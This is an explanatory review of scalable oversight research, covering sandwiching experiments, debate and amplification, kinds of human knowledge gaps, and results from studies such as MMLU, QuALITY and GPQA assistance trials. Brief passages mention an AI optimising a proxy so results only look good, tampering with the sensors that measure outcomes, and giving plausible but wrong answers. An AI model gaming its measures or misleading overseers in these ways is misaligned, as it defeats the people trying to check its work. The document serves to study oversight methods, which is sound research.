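# Teachable expertise gaps and capability gaps no human can close in AI oversight

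## Sandwiching experiments and the analogy they rest on

Developers train today's AI assistants largely on human judgment. People rate a model's outputs, and reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that this works well only when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If a model far more capable than its users wrote a million lines of complicated code, a human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the model answered questions about it honestly. Training on that reviewer's ratings would reward whatever looked right to the reviewer, even when it was wrong.

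Tasks vary in how hard they are for people to oversee. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. On harder tasks, a person can judge the result but not demonstrate it. For example, they may be unable to steer an oddly built robot through a backflip but still recognise a good one. On still harder tasks, a person cannot judge an answer even with an explanation, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or the flaw is too subtle to notice. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", including setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. Waiting several years to see how the economy did would provide very slow feedback to learn from. The usual shortcut is to measure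 a proxy, such as reported user satisfaction, but a system that optimises the proxy hard enough may learn to make results look good when they are not.

None of this requires a model that is trying to deceive anyone. Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that learns from human approval might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highly, and it could still give wrong answers that sound plausible.

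Researchers call the search for better methods scalable oversight. The phrase first referred to making good use of limited human supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), written mostly at the AI company Anthropic, uses it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so evidence on whether they work has to come from experiments.

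### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, found a way to experiment on this problem without a model that outperforms everyone. A model only has to be better than the particular people supervising it to be hard to supervise, and such models already existed in 2021. Cotra calls a model "narrowly superhuman" if it is, or could be, better than some sizeable group of people at some particular task.

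Cotra's main example is health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Its training data included a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But by default it continued the prompt as a random internet user might. So there was a gap between what the model could do and what people could get it to do, and people who knew less about illness than the model had no obvious way to tell when they had closed that gap.

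She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write a simple program that computes an adequate score, which excludes the Go program AlphaGo Zero. For these tasks, she proposed to "sandwich" the model between people who are less capable than it and people who are more capable, and then to work out how the less capable group could reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one version, researchers first use demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers to train a model to write short programs. They then try to match that performance through a process that people who cannot code can carry out. In another, the experts are fluent in English and French, while the weaker group is fluent in one of the languages and has at most a dictionary for the other.

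Cotra guessed that the weaker group would need a mixture of help: models that explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, a way of splitting the problem among many people, simpler explanations from the model itself, and better training for the human raters. She added two conditions. The procedure should not rely on the researchers' own understanding of the domain in ways that would not carry over to other domains, and the human work should not grow much if the model were ten or a hundred times bigger. Cotra's design deliberately excludes the best available overseers, though a company that only wanted a good product would ignore both conditions and hire them.

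Irving and Askell had sketched something similar two years earlier, with people in every role. Two experts in a field debate a question in front of a layperson. One expert is told to lie, and the experimenters see whether the layperson picks the honest one. Irving and Askell chose human debaters because the language models of 2019 could not hold a debate.

### The roles and the two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles. The *non-experts* understand the task and mean well but lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so without help they cannot do the task reliably or oversee a model doing it. The *model* has most or all of the skill and knowledge the task needs but does not reliably apply it. The *experts* have everything they need to oversee the model but serve only as a reference for measuring the others.

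The description of the model depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate number of good examples, would make it perform well. They count it as misaligned if it is capable in this sense but still performs badly when simply asked to do the task. A sandwiching experiment about medical advice therefore needs a model that has medical knowledge but fails to provide it when asked.

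The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to align the model using the oversight technique under test, stopping when they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then review its behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the technique and repeat the whole cycle until they can judge whether any technique of that type can align the model on the task. If none can, they also judge how often the technique fails and how much harm the failures are likely to do.

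In the inner loop for medical advice, people with no clinical training might question the model in many different ways and accept only advice that it gives consistently and backs with reasonable-sounding evidence. Once they say they are satisfied, clinicians grade the result. Bowman and colleagues offer this technique as an obvious first thing to try and do not expect it to work in every case. The long-run aim is a technique reliable enough that the inner loop gets the right result on the first attempt, with no outer loop to catch mistakes.

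Actual experiments simplify the full design. In their own trial run, Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used existing answer keys in place of live experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to users who want a website but cannot specify one professionally. In its larger tests, a language model plays the user, and another model marks the resulting specification against a list of requirements that the researchers drew up from real websites. Every version needs a *ground truth*, meaning correct answers against which researchers can score the method. This can be an answer key or checklist that exists before the weak overseer starts, or the verdict of live experts, given only after the overseer has finished.

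Sandwiching is a way of testing oversight methods and does not itself supply one. Three candidates come up throughout the field:

- **Debate**: two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who picks the winner.
- **Amplification**: a person answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones, with copies of the AI system answering the parts.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization**: developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will do better than the labels.

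### The analogy as a proportion

Bowman and colleagues say outright that the non-experts are in a situation analogous to the one people will face with more capable models. They have many tools, including access to a capable AI system that they cannot trust, and no straightforward way to be certain that any of their decisions is correct. As a proportion:

*novice : expert-level model :: expert : superhuman model*

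"Expert-level" slightly overstates the model's ability, since in the protocol the model performs worse than the experts when someone simply prompts it. The term describes what the model could do with good supervision. A bigger problem is that the analogy includes only overseers and systems, while an experiment also needs someone to grade the result.

| | Sandwiching experiment | Real case |
|---|---|---|
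| Overseer | Novice | Human expert |
| System | Model with roughly expert ability | Superhuman model |
| What the overseer lacks | Knowledge that experts have | Knowledge or skill that perhaps no human has |
| Who marks the result | Expert, or an answer key | Nobody |

Irving and Askell had already explained why the fourth place in the right-hand column is empty. People want to use debate on questions that have no other source of truth, because if they had one they would train models on it directly. But without a source of truth nobody can measure whether debate gave the correct answer, so experimenters have to pick questions whose answers somebody knows. Burns and colleagues, who used a small model in the overseer's role and a larger one in the system's, have the same problem. They score their results against correct labels, and they acknowledge that such labels will not exist for superhuman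 models' work on tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

To imitate the real case, Bowman and colleagues impose an artificial rule that the non-experts get no help or input from the experts, "including preexisting written materials". In the medical example, this means participants may not consult clinicians during the inner loop or look things up in the medical literature. (Cotra was looser, allowing a dictionary and models that summarise papers.) The rule puts participants in the position of people who have nobody to ask, but it does so by withholding knowledge that already exists. Clinicians have it, textbooks explain it in words students can follow, and a participant who broke the rule could learn it. The model itself learned medicine from text that people had written. If a system discovered something new, its overseers would have no experts or textbooks to learn it from, and no rule about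 what participants may read can reproduce that situation.

Cotra recognized that her design has a limit, and in an appendix she asks what happens once a model is better than all humans at some fuzzy task, such as stock-picking. She starts by assuming that whatever helped weaker people reproduce stronger people's judgments has a good chance of continuing to work. Her argument is inductive and depends on two conditions. The experts' expertise must not have leaked into the tools that assist the novices, and similar tools must have worked across several domains and for people at several levels of ability. If both hold, she sees no particular reason for the tools to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. The argument gives much weaker support for expecting the tools to work on a system far more capable than any human.

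Cotra also suggests partial substitutes for the missing marker. Researchers could give the same assistance to top hedge fund analysts and to ordinary people, train one model on each group's feedback, and see whether the two models behave alike. If they do, that would suggest the overseers' own expertise had stopped mattering, although both groups could be wrong in the same way. Researchers could also wait a year and see which stocks went up. Cotra would use such hindsight to check a technique but finds it "scary" to depend on it entirely, because a sufficiently strong system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that measure the outcome. Her most speculative suggestion is to build tools that let experts look inside the model and learn why it does what it does.

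### Teachable gaps, unheld knowledge and unclosable gaps

An overseer can lack knowledge in several different ways. In a *teachable gap*, some people have the missing knowledge or skill and could teach it to others. For example, a layperson may not know what to do about a given set of symptoms, but a doctor does, and medical schools train laypeople to become doctors. Sandwiching experiments study teachable gaps when they use expert graders from an established field.

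*Unheld knowledge* is knowledge or skill that no human has now, whether or not a human could learn it. For example, in 2026 AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function. No human knew the argument until people studied the proof. Human experts have since worked through it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), so this unheld knowledge was learnable.

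An *unclosable gap* is one that no human could close by learning, given any feasible time and help. It is hard to find examples that are certain, but raw computation is a good candidate. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, note that early chess engines owed their superhuman strength to considering vastly more variations than a human player can. A player can learn exactly how such a search works and follow any single line of it, but no known training gets anyone close to running the whole search in their head at the engine's speed. A player can get the result from a computer without gaining the ability to run the search themselves.

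"No human knows it" and "no human could learn it" are different claims, and only the second implies a gap that can't be closed. Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They hypothesised that it has some knowledge humans lack, which they write as *M − H* (machine knowledge minus human knowledge), and that people can learn it. This hypothesis would contradict itself if the two claims were the same. One person who has the knowledge is enough to refute the first claim, but a failed lesson doesn't establish the second, because that claim covers every feasible way of teaching and the lesson tested only one.

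Writing on oversight moves easily between expertise gaps that teaching can close and capability gaps that no human can close. Irving and Askell mention questions that may need "deeper expertise than any human possesses", which is a claim about what people currently know. Burns and colleagues make a much stronger claim when they expect behaviour "that humans cannot fully understand".

Some gaps cannot yet be classified as teachable or beyond any human. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step, with no conventional paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed all the steps with several checking programs.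 According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People know that the hypothesis is true, but at the time of those reports nobody could explain why. The proof's length does not settle whether anyone could learn the argument, because a shorter proof may exist.

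## Kinds of gap, and whether any knowledge is closed to humans

A reader could fail to understand the Riemann proof for several reasons. They might not have the file, not know the definitions it uses, or have too little practice with Lean to get through it. Even a fluent reader might not live long enough to finish it. The argument might also depend on an idea no human can form, though nobody has shown that it does. These gaps have different remedies, and most of them give no reason to think they can't be closed.

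### What an overseer can be missing

| What is missing | Example | What would close the gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text | A participant in an experiment may not open the medical textbook | Permission to read it | Minutes |
| Facts | A layperson does not know which drugs interact | Study | Hours to years |
| A practised skill | A trainee cannot yet read an X-ray | Practice, with some way to find out which attempts were right | Months to years |
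| Computing power or time | A chess player cannot search as many positions as an engine | A computer can supply the result, but no known training supplies the ability | Having to trust the computer |
| A concept | A child has no notion of a prime number | Somebody passes on the idea, or invents it | Small if a teacher has it, otherwise unknown |

Real gaps usually combine these kinds. A layperson who has a clinical guideline still needs facts to understand its terms and practice to apply it to a patient. A missing concept is the hardest gap to plan for, because nobody can list what the overseer should study until somebody has the concept.

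Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. If the source is computing power, people lack speed and memory. If it is new reasoning, they lack a skill, or perhaps a concept that connects what they already know. If it is new knowledge, they lack facts or concepts. Schut and colleagues set computing power aside and call the other two "super-human knowledge". But a single system can draw on several of these sources. AlphaZero chooses its moves using both a trained neural network and a search through possible continuations, so we can't tell from a surprising move alone whether people lack an idea or only the speed to search.

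### Skill that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, began his 1967 book *The Tacit Dimension* by observing that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how. Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that it is unclear whether Polanyi means people cannot tell such things at a given moment or that they never could. Only the second reading would make a skill permanently impossible to teach in words, and even then people might learn it by practice.

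Sometimes a skill can be correctly described in words, but the description doesn't help people perform it. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. To correct a lean of angle *α* at speed *v*, the rider must steer a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*. Nobody can ride by applying this formula, though anyone can memorise it in a minute. The sociologist Harry Collins remarks that a robot with much faster reactions might be able to ride this way.

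Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, like balancing on a bike.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules for using a language.

Teaching can close a gap in relational knowledge, but nobody has done it yet. Somatic knowledge takes practice, and a newcomer presumably picks up collective knowledge by living among the people who share it.

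Collins had seen the limits of written instructions in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser that American laboratories already had working. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had got something crucial from personal contact with other people. For example, a particular electrical lead had to be short because of its inductance. Early builders got this right without knowing it mattered, because they copied designs with short leads. Thornton doubts that this was knowledge, since nobody was paying attention to the length. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who measures oversight only by results, because a group can reliably succeed thanks to a fact that none of its members knows, then fail as soon as somebody changes the design.

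Chick sexing is a well-known case of a skill that looked like a gift. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a rooster's comb appears only a month after hatching. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that the Japanese discovered a visual method in the late 1920s and demonstrated it in Canada in 1934. In early letters quoted in Canadian Poultry Magazine, the writers asked whether it worked only for a few Japanese people with "an extra sense of the power of deduction". Schools for sexers opened in Washington and California in 1934, so people elsewhere could evidently learn it, but learning was slow. Five professionals told Biederman and Shiffrar that they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They learned by sexing live birds, which experts then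 checked. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Carlson circled the part that mattered in each of 18 photographs of chicks' genitals. The researchers noticed that a bump in the circled area, about the size of a pinhead, was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They put the rule on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read, and tested it on students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing. People who read the sheet improved from 60.5% correct to 84%. A comparison group of 16 who took the test twice without the sheet went from 59% to 54%. Five professional chick sexers scored 72% on the same photographs.

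After instruction, the novices also judged the photographs more like professionals did. The correlation between how difficult the two groups found each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely, though, that their trainees could have matched professionals on the job after a minute's reading, since some hatcheries demanded 99% accuracy. The photographs came from a study of rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had ever seen pictures of this kind. With a live chick, professionals can press on the bump and watch it change shape, and handling the bird is itself a skill. They also spent much of their long training on rare types for which the simple rule fails.

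So chick sexing was always a teachable gap, and the written rule made part of it much easier to close. This is a good reason to doubt that a skill is unteachable just because its holders can't explain it. But the researchers found the rule by studying a man who already had the skill, and hatcheries could settle a disputed case by cutting the bird open. With unheld knowledge, there is no human expert to study, and there may be no such direct way to settle disputed cases.

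### Computations too long to survey

A person could not work through every step of a weather simulation, even with instructions. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that bear on whether to believe its result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The first definition covers even a novice who has not yet read the manual, while the second is close to describing a gap no human can close.

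Humphreys argues that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. Some philosophers reply that anything in a simulation could in principle be worked out without a computer, which Humphreys calls a "philosophical fantasy". A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting. Similarly, what people can do in practice is the right standard for an overseer who has to decide this month whether to trust a system.

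It does make opacity depend on which methods people know. For example, people can solve the equations of a double pendulum only numerically, through a long series of computed steps. Humphreys grants that if mathematicians found an exact solution, the opacity would disappear. A computation that nobody can survey may therefore have a short replacement, and often nobody knows whether it does. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits cases where people understand a program's overall method but cannot trace a particular run.

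More computing power would not always be enough to make a process understandable. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and someone without the concepts of turbulence and temperature would have trouble finding them in it. Even with unlimited time to read the tape, a person might still lack the concepts needed to understand it.

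People sometimes rely on a process even when they can't see how it works. Crooked Timber (2026) notes that many of our own brain processes are inaccessible to us, even though we can track their inputs and outputs. People trust their ability to recognise faces because it has usually been right, without examining how it works.

### Holding, following and checking a chess move

An overseer can relate to a piece of knowledge in three ways. They can *hold* it, which means knowing it well enough to use it. They can *follow* an explanation that uses it. Or they can *check* a result, which means confirming it without having the knowledge.

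Schut and colleagues give a chess position in which these differ. Most players with the white pieces would capture on h5 with a rook and continue their play on the kingside, the right half of the board from White's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side, which they describe as the only plan that maintains White's advantage. A master who looked at the queen move would probably reject it.

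To have learned the idea, the master would have to find similar moves in positions they had never seen, not just remember this one. The best players can apparently learn to do this, since four grandmasters got better at finding such moves after studying AlphaZero's choices. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players acquire fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero has none. If they are right, part of what a master lacks is a new way of using familiar chess concepts.

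Following a line of play is easier than finding it, up to a point. The published part of AlphaZero's calculation covers three replies by Black. In one, White's knight takes a bishop with check, a pawn recaptures, and White's queen captures on c6. A master can easily play through these moves and understand each one. The longest line runs for eight White moves and ends with the verdict "White is better". The master may still wonder why AlphaZero looked at these lines and not others, or how anyone would have thought of the queen move in the first place. A master can understand the explanation "Regroup on the queenside" and still fail to find the next such plan.

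A claim that the queen move wins by force would be hard to check by playing on. It would mean that White has an answer to every reply by Black that keeps the win, all the way to checkmate, and a single game tests only one sequence of replies. If Black has three sensible replies at each of ten turns, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences to test, even when White's answer to each reply is already known. A master can check a short forced checkmate completely, but not a long plan.

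The result of a game also depends on who plays it. A master who takes over White's position may spoil a winning plan with later mistakes, and a bad move may win against a weak opponent. AlphaZero could play both sides, but then the master would be relying on the system whose judgment is in question. The claim about the published position is only that White keeps an advantage, so evaluating even the final position of the line takes judgment. The master could have strong players or independent engines play many games from the published position, half starting with the rook capture and half with the queen move, and count the results. The master could then be fairly confident that the queen move was better and still have no idea why.

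### Are some concepts closed to human minds?

The philosophical argument for permanent limits on human knowledge starts from the limits of other animals. McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property or theory. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the property of being an electron. A property that one type of mind cannot grasp may be open to another, and is no less real.

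McGinn imagines a mind built on David Hume's theory that every idea is a copy of a sense impression. Such a mind could never represent atoms, because it could never perceive one, so modern physics would be permanently beyond it. It might still notice that physical objects behave in ways that need explaining. One can add that, although cognitive closure would prevent this mind from holding or following atomic theory, it could still check some of the theory's results by watching whether predictions about visible things come true.

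McGinn thinks that humans are in this position with respect to consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain conscious experience, but that people cannot form the concept of that property. Introspection reveals our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Perception reveals only the brain's spatial properties, and none of these seems able to explain an experience. Inference doesn't help either, because theories formed to explain physical observations introduce only the properties needed to explain them, and consciousness is not among those observations. Jerry Fodor remarked in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his London Review of Books review of McGinn, that not being smart enough and being smart in the wrong way may be the same thing. McGinn treats them as different, since he holds that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still fail to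 explain consciousness if they formed concepts as we do.

McGinn's argument is open to doubt. He concedes that a long history of failure is suggestive but hardly conclusive, and that John Locke seems to have been wrong to place the true science of matter beyond human reach. Demircioğlu argues in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for thinking humans can't find the explanation are incompatible with his claim that a natural explanation exists.

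Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument does not apply to everything a machine might discover. It depends on concepts that come from perception and introspection, and he says that mathematical concepts do not seem tied to either. So it gives no reason to expect that humans would be unable to understand the idea behind a machine's proof. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) raises a separate worry that human mathematics may be deeply limited because people ultimately formulate it in human language, but the paper does not identify a theorem that people cannot understand.

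In a more general argument, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says that the existence of mysteries is a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genetic endowment that lets humans grow arms and legs also prevents them from growing wings, and he expects it to allow some kinds of thought and rule out others in the same way. Rats cannot learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. A differently built intelligence might find our mysteries simple.

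This makes it plausible that human thought has some limit, but it does not establish where the limit is or whether any machine is beyond it. Chomsky's own examples also suggest that tools can partly make up for a missing capacity. Humans lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes duplicate their feats with instruments.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that some knowledge is closed to humans. In passages from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says that if we lack speed and memory, computers can make up for it, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. He regards the claim that we couldn't understand something even with such help as a claim that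 the world is inexplicable, no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that humans are *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that can be explained.

Deutsch bases the first half of this on the theory of computation. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says that brains are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any computable program given enough time and memory. If an alien or an AI had special hardware for some concept, a device that computed the same signals as that hardware could supply them to a human brain.

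One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies that running a computation differs from understanding it. They say they could probably compute a huge value of the fast-growing Ackermann function with an endless notebook and endless time, but that this would have little to do with grasping the result. Another says that as a kindergartner they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic but would have had no idea why they were doing it. This is a serious objection to any argument that infers universal understanding directly from universal computation. Another participant points out that Deutsch does not simply equate the two, because he treats becoming an explainer as a further jump. But then he needs a separate reason to think that humans have made that jump completely.

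Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism is weaker than it looks, because a limit on human concepts could have the same sort of biological cause as a rat's inability to grasp primes. He has a stronger argument when he tells Patel that anyone who says something is impossible owes an explanation of why. Merely saying that humans might have limits doesn't provide one, though McGinn does offer an explanation, whatever its faults. Deutsch also concedes to Patel that his own view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong.

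Chomsky replies directly to Deutsch that infinite does not mean limitless. There are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is Greek, and the infinite set of integers leaves out most real numbers. This counters anyone who infers from endless progress that nothing is out of reach, but it does not address the argument from universal computation, which Chomsky's lecture doesn't discuss.

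### Learnable in principle, in more years than a person has

Deutsch's position is compatible with many gaps that no actual person could close. He tells Patel that we could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, in the age of the universe. He attributes this to limits of speed and memory, not of understanding, and says technology can raise both to match anything else in the universe. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain so easily. Today's overseers have no such technology, and a commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that even an augmented future self who understood everything could not explain it all to the present self.

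Deutsch's earlier book *The Fabric of Reality* contains the best answer to the complaint about memory. Nobody could memorise every recorded observation of the planets, but many astronomers understand planetary motion as fully as anyone does, because one theory covers all the observations. Understanding depends more on having the right concepts than on storing facts.

This helps only where a short theory exists, and counting shows that one often doesn't. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ possible descriptions shorter than *n* − *k* digits. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than *k* digits shorter than itself. For *k* = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Most long strings have no pattern, and nobody needs to understand them. The counting rules out a guarantee that every truth can be compressed enough for a human to understand, but it doesn't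 show that any important discovery is incompressible.

At five minutes a page and 2,000 working hours a year, reading the 250,000-page attempt at a readable Riemann proof would take a little over ten years. That is an absurdly long time, but the task is still teachable. At an hour a page, which is not slow for difficult mathematics, it would take 125 years. No reader would live long enough to finish, even if every page were perfectly intelligible, so someone would need to find a shorter proof.

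Twenty-five readers could split the pages and finish in five years at the slower pace, and together they might check the whole argument. Humphreys notes that science already divides work this way, so sometimes no one person understands all of a result. Even if the team checked the whole proof, it might not include anyone who could explain why the theorem is true.

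## What novice-versus-expert experiments actually bridge

The gaps in oversight experiments are much smaller than the gap between a reader and a 250,000-page proof. Most of the novices answered multiple-choice questions whose answers someone had already written down. They lacked a fact, a text or the time to read it, and only a few experiments have tested a gap in skill. The kind of gap matters because it determines what the system has to give the overseer. Quoting a text can give the overseer a missing passage but not the ability to reason about it.

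### Facts from a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues were the first to test Cotra's proposal. Their participants chatted freely with a language model and then picked an answer. One group answered MMLU questions, which come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Many of these questions need specialised knowledge. The other group answered QuALITY questions, which test whether people have understood a short story of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, although reading a story that long usually takes 15 to 30.

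The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each set. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The model had 52 billion parameters and was trained as a helpful assistant. Participants who suspected an answer was made up could press a reset button to clear the conversation from the model's context and ask again.

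| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90% | 94% |

This study did not measure expert performance. The 90% figure for MMLU is its creators' guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the 94% figure for QuALITY comes from earlier readers who had no time limit. If those figures are accurate, the model's help closed a little over half of the gap between one unaided person and the experts on MMLU, and just under two thirds on QuALITY.

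On MMLU, the model scored 57% when asked directly, the same as the people it was helping, and a confidence-weighted vote among the four unaided people matched its best result. The person and the model together did better than either alone because they had different strengths. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and single facts before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also gave the model each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting it in between, and looked for inconsistencies. So the model mostly supplied facts, and the person did much of the reasoning. This arrangement depends on the person being the better reasoner, which an overseer of a superhuman system could not count on.

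In the QuALITY experiment, by contrast, participants had the whole story on their screens and lacked only time. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked it up in the story. Even a paraphrase often included a distinctive phrase, such as "radium gun", that they could search for. Most could presumably have closed the gap themselves with another half hour.

Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants, one from each group's results. One scored 84% alone on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57%, and the other scored 89% alone on QuALITY, against 49%. Both beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues couldn't fully rule out cheating but thought that these two people were simply very good at trivia and at speed-reading. Excluding them makes sense because people who outperform the model are not weak overseers and so don't have the gap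 the experiment was about. But as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, it also makes it harder to see when the model's help adds nothing.

Participants saw the correct answer after each question because Bowman and colleagues wanted them to try many strategies and find out which ones worked. The researchers didn't expect this feedback to teach the material, and accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But the feedback removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is deciding without an answer key whether your method is reliable enough to use.

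Participants were not well calibrated even with the feedback. The model's help raised their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. Pooling their votes made the overconfidence worse. On 84 of the 100 questions, the pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right, so the group was almost certain of about 16 wrong answers. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

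Models have improved so much since 2022 that the accuracies are out of date. The overconfidence may last longer, because a better model's mistakes could be fewer but harder to spot.

### Questions that web search did not answer

MMLU participants could not search the web, so part of their gap came from being unable to look things up. *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) removed that restriction. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the right field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even though they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

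Even with unrestricted web access, these people therefore scored only about nine percentage points above chance. Presumably they often couldn't tell which page they needed, or couldn't apply it when they found it. The gap is still teachable, and the PhD students among the experts were partway through learning the material, but it takes years to close. The results also cast doubt on the idea that an overseer can check any answer if given unrestricted access to information. GPQA measures a gap that other researchers can try to bridge, but it doesn't test an oversight method.

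Many evaluations use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and later models have scored much higher.

Once a model outscores the experts on GPQA, its ability no longer falls between that of laypeople and experts, but researchers can still check answers against the key. They could then put the experts in the overseer's role. That would be closer than any experiment with laypeople to overseeing a model that surpasses all humans, although the person who wrote each question would still have the missing knowledge.

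### A story that only the debaters have read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY stories, but created the gap by not letting the judge see the story at all. Two people who had read it argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The stories are science fiction, so general knowledge did not help the judge. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

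On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation from the story. Software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. The judge's score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% would score −1. Michael and colleagues included the penalty for continuing because debaters with unlimited turns could eventually quote the entire story, and then there would be no gap left to study.

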